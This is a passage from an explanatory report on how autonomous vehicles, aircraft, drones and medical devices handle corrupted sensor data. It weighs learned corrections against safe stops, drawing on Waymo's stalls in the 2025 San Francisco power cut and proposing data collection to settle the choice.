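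Miao and colleagues proved that this keeps the car safe under two main assumptions. The preimage must contain the true situation, and any action that is safe in a more dangerous situation must also be safe in a less dangerous one. They measured danger by how close the car was to the vehicle ahead or the edge of its lane, or by how far it had turned away from the direction of the road.

In practice, the preimage came from a second network rather than from a contract. This network was trained on 5,000 pairs of readings and true situations, collected in three hours of simulated driving. Its settings are random within learned limits, so running it repeatedly on one reading gives a range of possible situations.

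A car that always braked to a stop would meet the safety condition, so Miao and colleagues also required the correction to interfere as little as possible. The correction made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and those drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect readings. In clear weather, it added about 2.6% to driving time, although the original network was already safe there without it.

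In the other 12 scenarios, the true situation fell outside the second network's learned range at least once. For example, if the range for a reading of 56 m runs only from 40 to 58 m but the true distance is 18 m, the controller receives 40 m and brakes too late. On new data, the range contained the true situation 91.2% of the time, and no method that learns from examples can guarantee 100%.

The choice of controller also seems to have mattered. Nine of the 12 failures happened with one of the three steering methods, three with another, and none with the third, although all three used the same networks. A good controller may be able to recover from an occasional miss.

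A more serious limitation is that the method treats caution as harmless. The simulation describes the car and the vehicle ahead, but no vehicle behind, so braking hard for a car that was really 45 m away carried no penalty except lost time. On a busy motorway, there may be no single situation that is the most dangerous for every action, because braking reduces the risk from a short gap ahead but increases the risk from a short gap behind.

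### Robotaxis that blocked the road

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

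Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up and cars waited in the road. Nothing suggests that their inputs were corrupted, so the case is evidence about the harm of a cautious fallback, whatever triggers it.

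KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. If 1,500 cars request help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the 70 operators would need almost 11 minutes to answer them all. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company.

One car waiting two minutes at a junction does little harm, but the harm per car is much greater when a single cause stops hundreds of cars, because they block one another's routes and need the same operators at once. A designer who estimates F from isolated stops will therefore set it too low. ICAO's stricter continuity limits for busy airspace address the same problem. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and has since changed its software to let cars cross dark junctions more decisively during power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows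 the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake or during a fire, when clear roads matter most.

Waymo's cars have caused harm in floods both by continuing and by stopping. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a passenger who escaped through a window after a car drove into floodwater. After several such incidents, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted service in severe weather. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several cars couldn't get through flooded streets in the city and caused traffic jams, and the company paused service there. A traffic jam is clearly the better of the two outcomes, unless it delays an ambulance.

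Cars that kept going have also been dangerous on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company then paused such rides nationwide. But the two fatal crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live lanes suggest that stopping in a freeway lane would be no solution. A car that can't handle a construction zone needs to recognise it early enough to leave the road.

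Many blockages are only a nuisance. Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 and some ran out of power, but ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) mentions no injuries. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. That figure supports the company's overall safety case, but it doesn't include harm from delayed ambulances and fire engines. All these cases involve one company, so we can't tell from them whether other designs stop less often or in better places.

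### Machines that cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop, but its crew can often do without the function that depends on the bad data. When two angle-of-attack vanes froze on an Airbus A321 in 2014, the crew restored normal control by switching off a unit, which disabled the computers' automatic stall protection. This works for a protective function that pilots can replace with their own attention for an hour. They could not switch off all speed and attitude information at once, so correction is most valuable for measurements that nobody on board can do without.

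Aircraft operators can also make some rejections before take-off. They can check whether enough satellites will be in view and delay the flight if not, which is much safer than losing guidance in the air. Joerger and colleagues used the newer assumptions, which don't rely on this check, so poor satellite coverage counts as an interruption in flight, which has a stricter limit.

A small drone can stop sooner than an airliner but not as quickly as a car, because it has to land first, and it needs to know its position while it descends. Suppose it loses GPS at a height of 30 m and can descend at 2 m/s, so landing takes 15 seconds. An accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² would make its estimated position wrong by 10 m after 20 seconds. If it has 10 m of clear space around it, it can wait 5 seconds for GPS to return before it has to start landing.

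Medical devices vary in how safely they can stop. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan can reject a bad image, which takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. An automated insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor can't keep adjusting the dose, but switching off the insulin for hours would be dangerous. Such pumps typically return to a preset rate, which requires no sensor data. The case for correction is weaker where such a fallback exists, because the machine can keep working at a reduced level without relying on estimated data.

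### Data that would settle the choice

Manufacturers could measure the error rate of a correction without putting anyone at risk. While a car drives on healthy data, its software can hide one sensor's readings from the correction for ten seconds and compare the correction's estimate with the hidden readings. If 1,000 cars did this ten times a day, they would produce a million tests in 100 days. A correction that is wrong once in 10,000 uses would fail about 100 of these tests, which is enough to estimate its error rate to within about 20%.

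These tests would miss cases where one cause damages several sensors, because all the sensors are healthy during the test. Manufacturers would also need to examine real failures and report the error rate separately for fog, heavy rain, darkness and each type of fault. In the motorway example, the correction is worth using for ten seconds if it is wrong less than about once in 1,000 uses. Showing this for fog alone takes about 3,000 real uses in fog without a dangerous error.

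Data on stopping is harder to find. Operators would have to record every unplanned stop, including its place, cause and duration, the speed of surrounding traffic, any collision, and any emergency vehicle it delayed. If one in 1,000 stops in a live lane leads to a crash, a useful estimate of the crash rate would require records of about 10,000 such stops. At the hearing on the San Francisco power cut, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Regulators could require these records as a condition of a permit and ask operators to report simultaneous stops separately.

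Rough figures would often be enough to choose between continuing and stopping. If the correction in the motorway example were wrong three times as often as the designers believed, and stopping were only a third as dangerous, continuing for ten seconds would still be the better choice, with an expected harm of 310 points against 333 for stopping. In the car park, stopping would remain the better choice even if the software reported every hidden fault, because the expected harm from wrong corrections alone is 2 points, against 1 for stopping.
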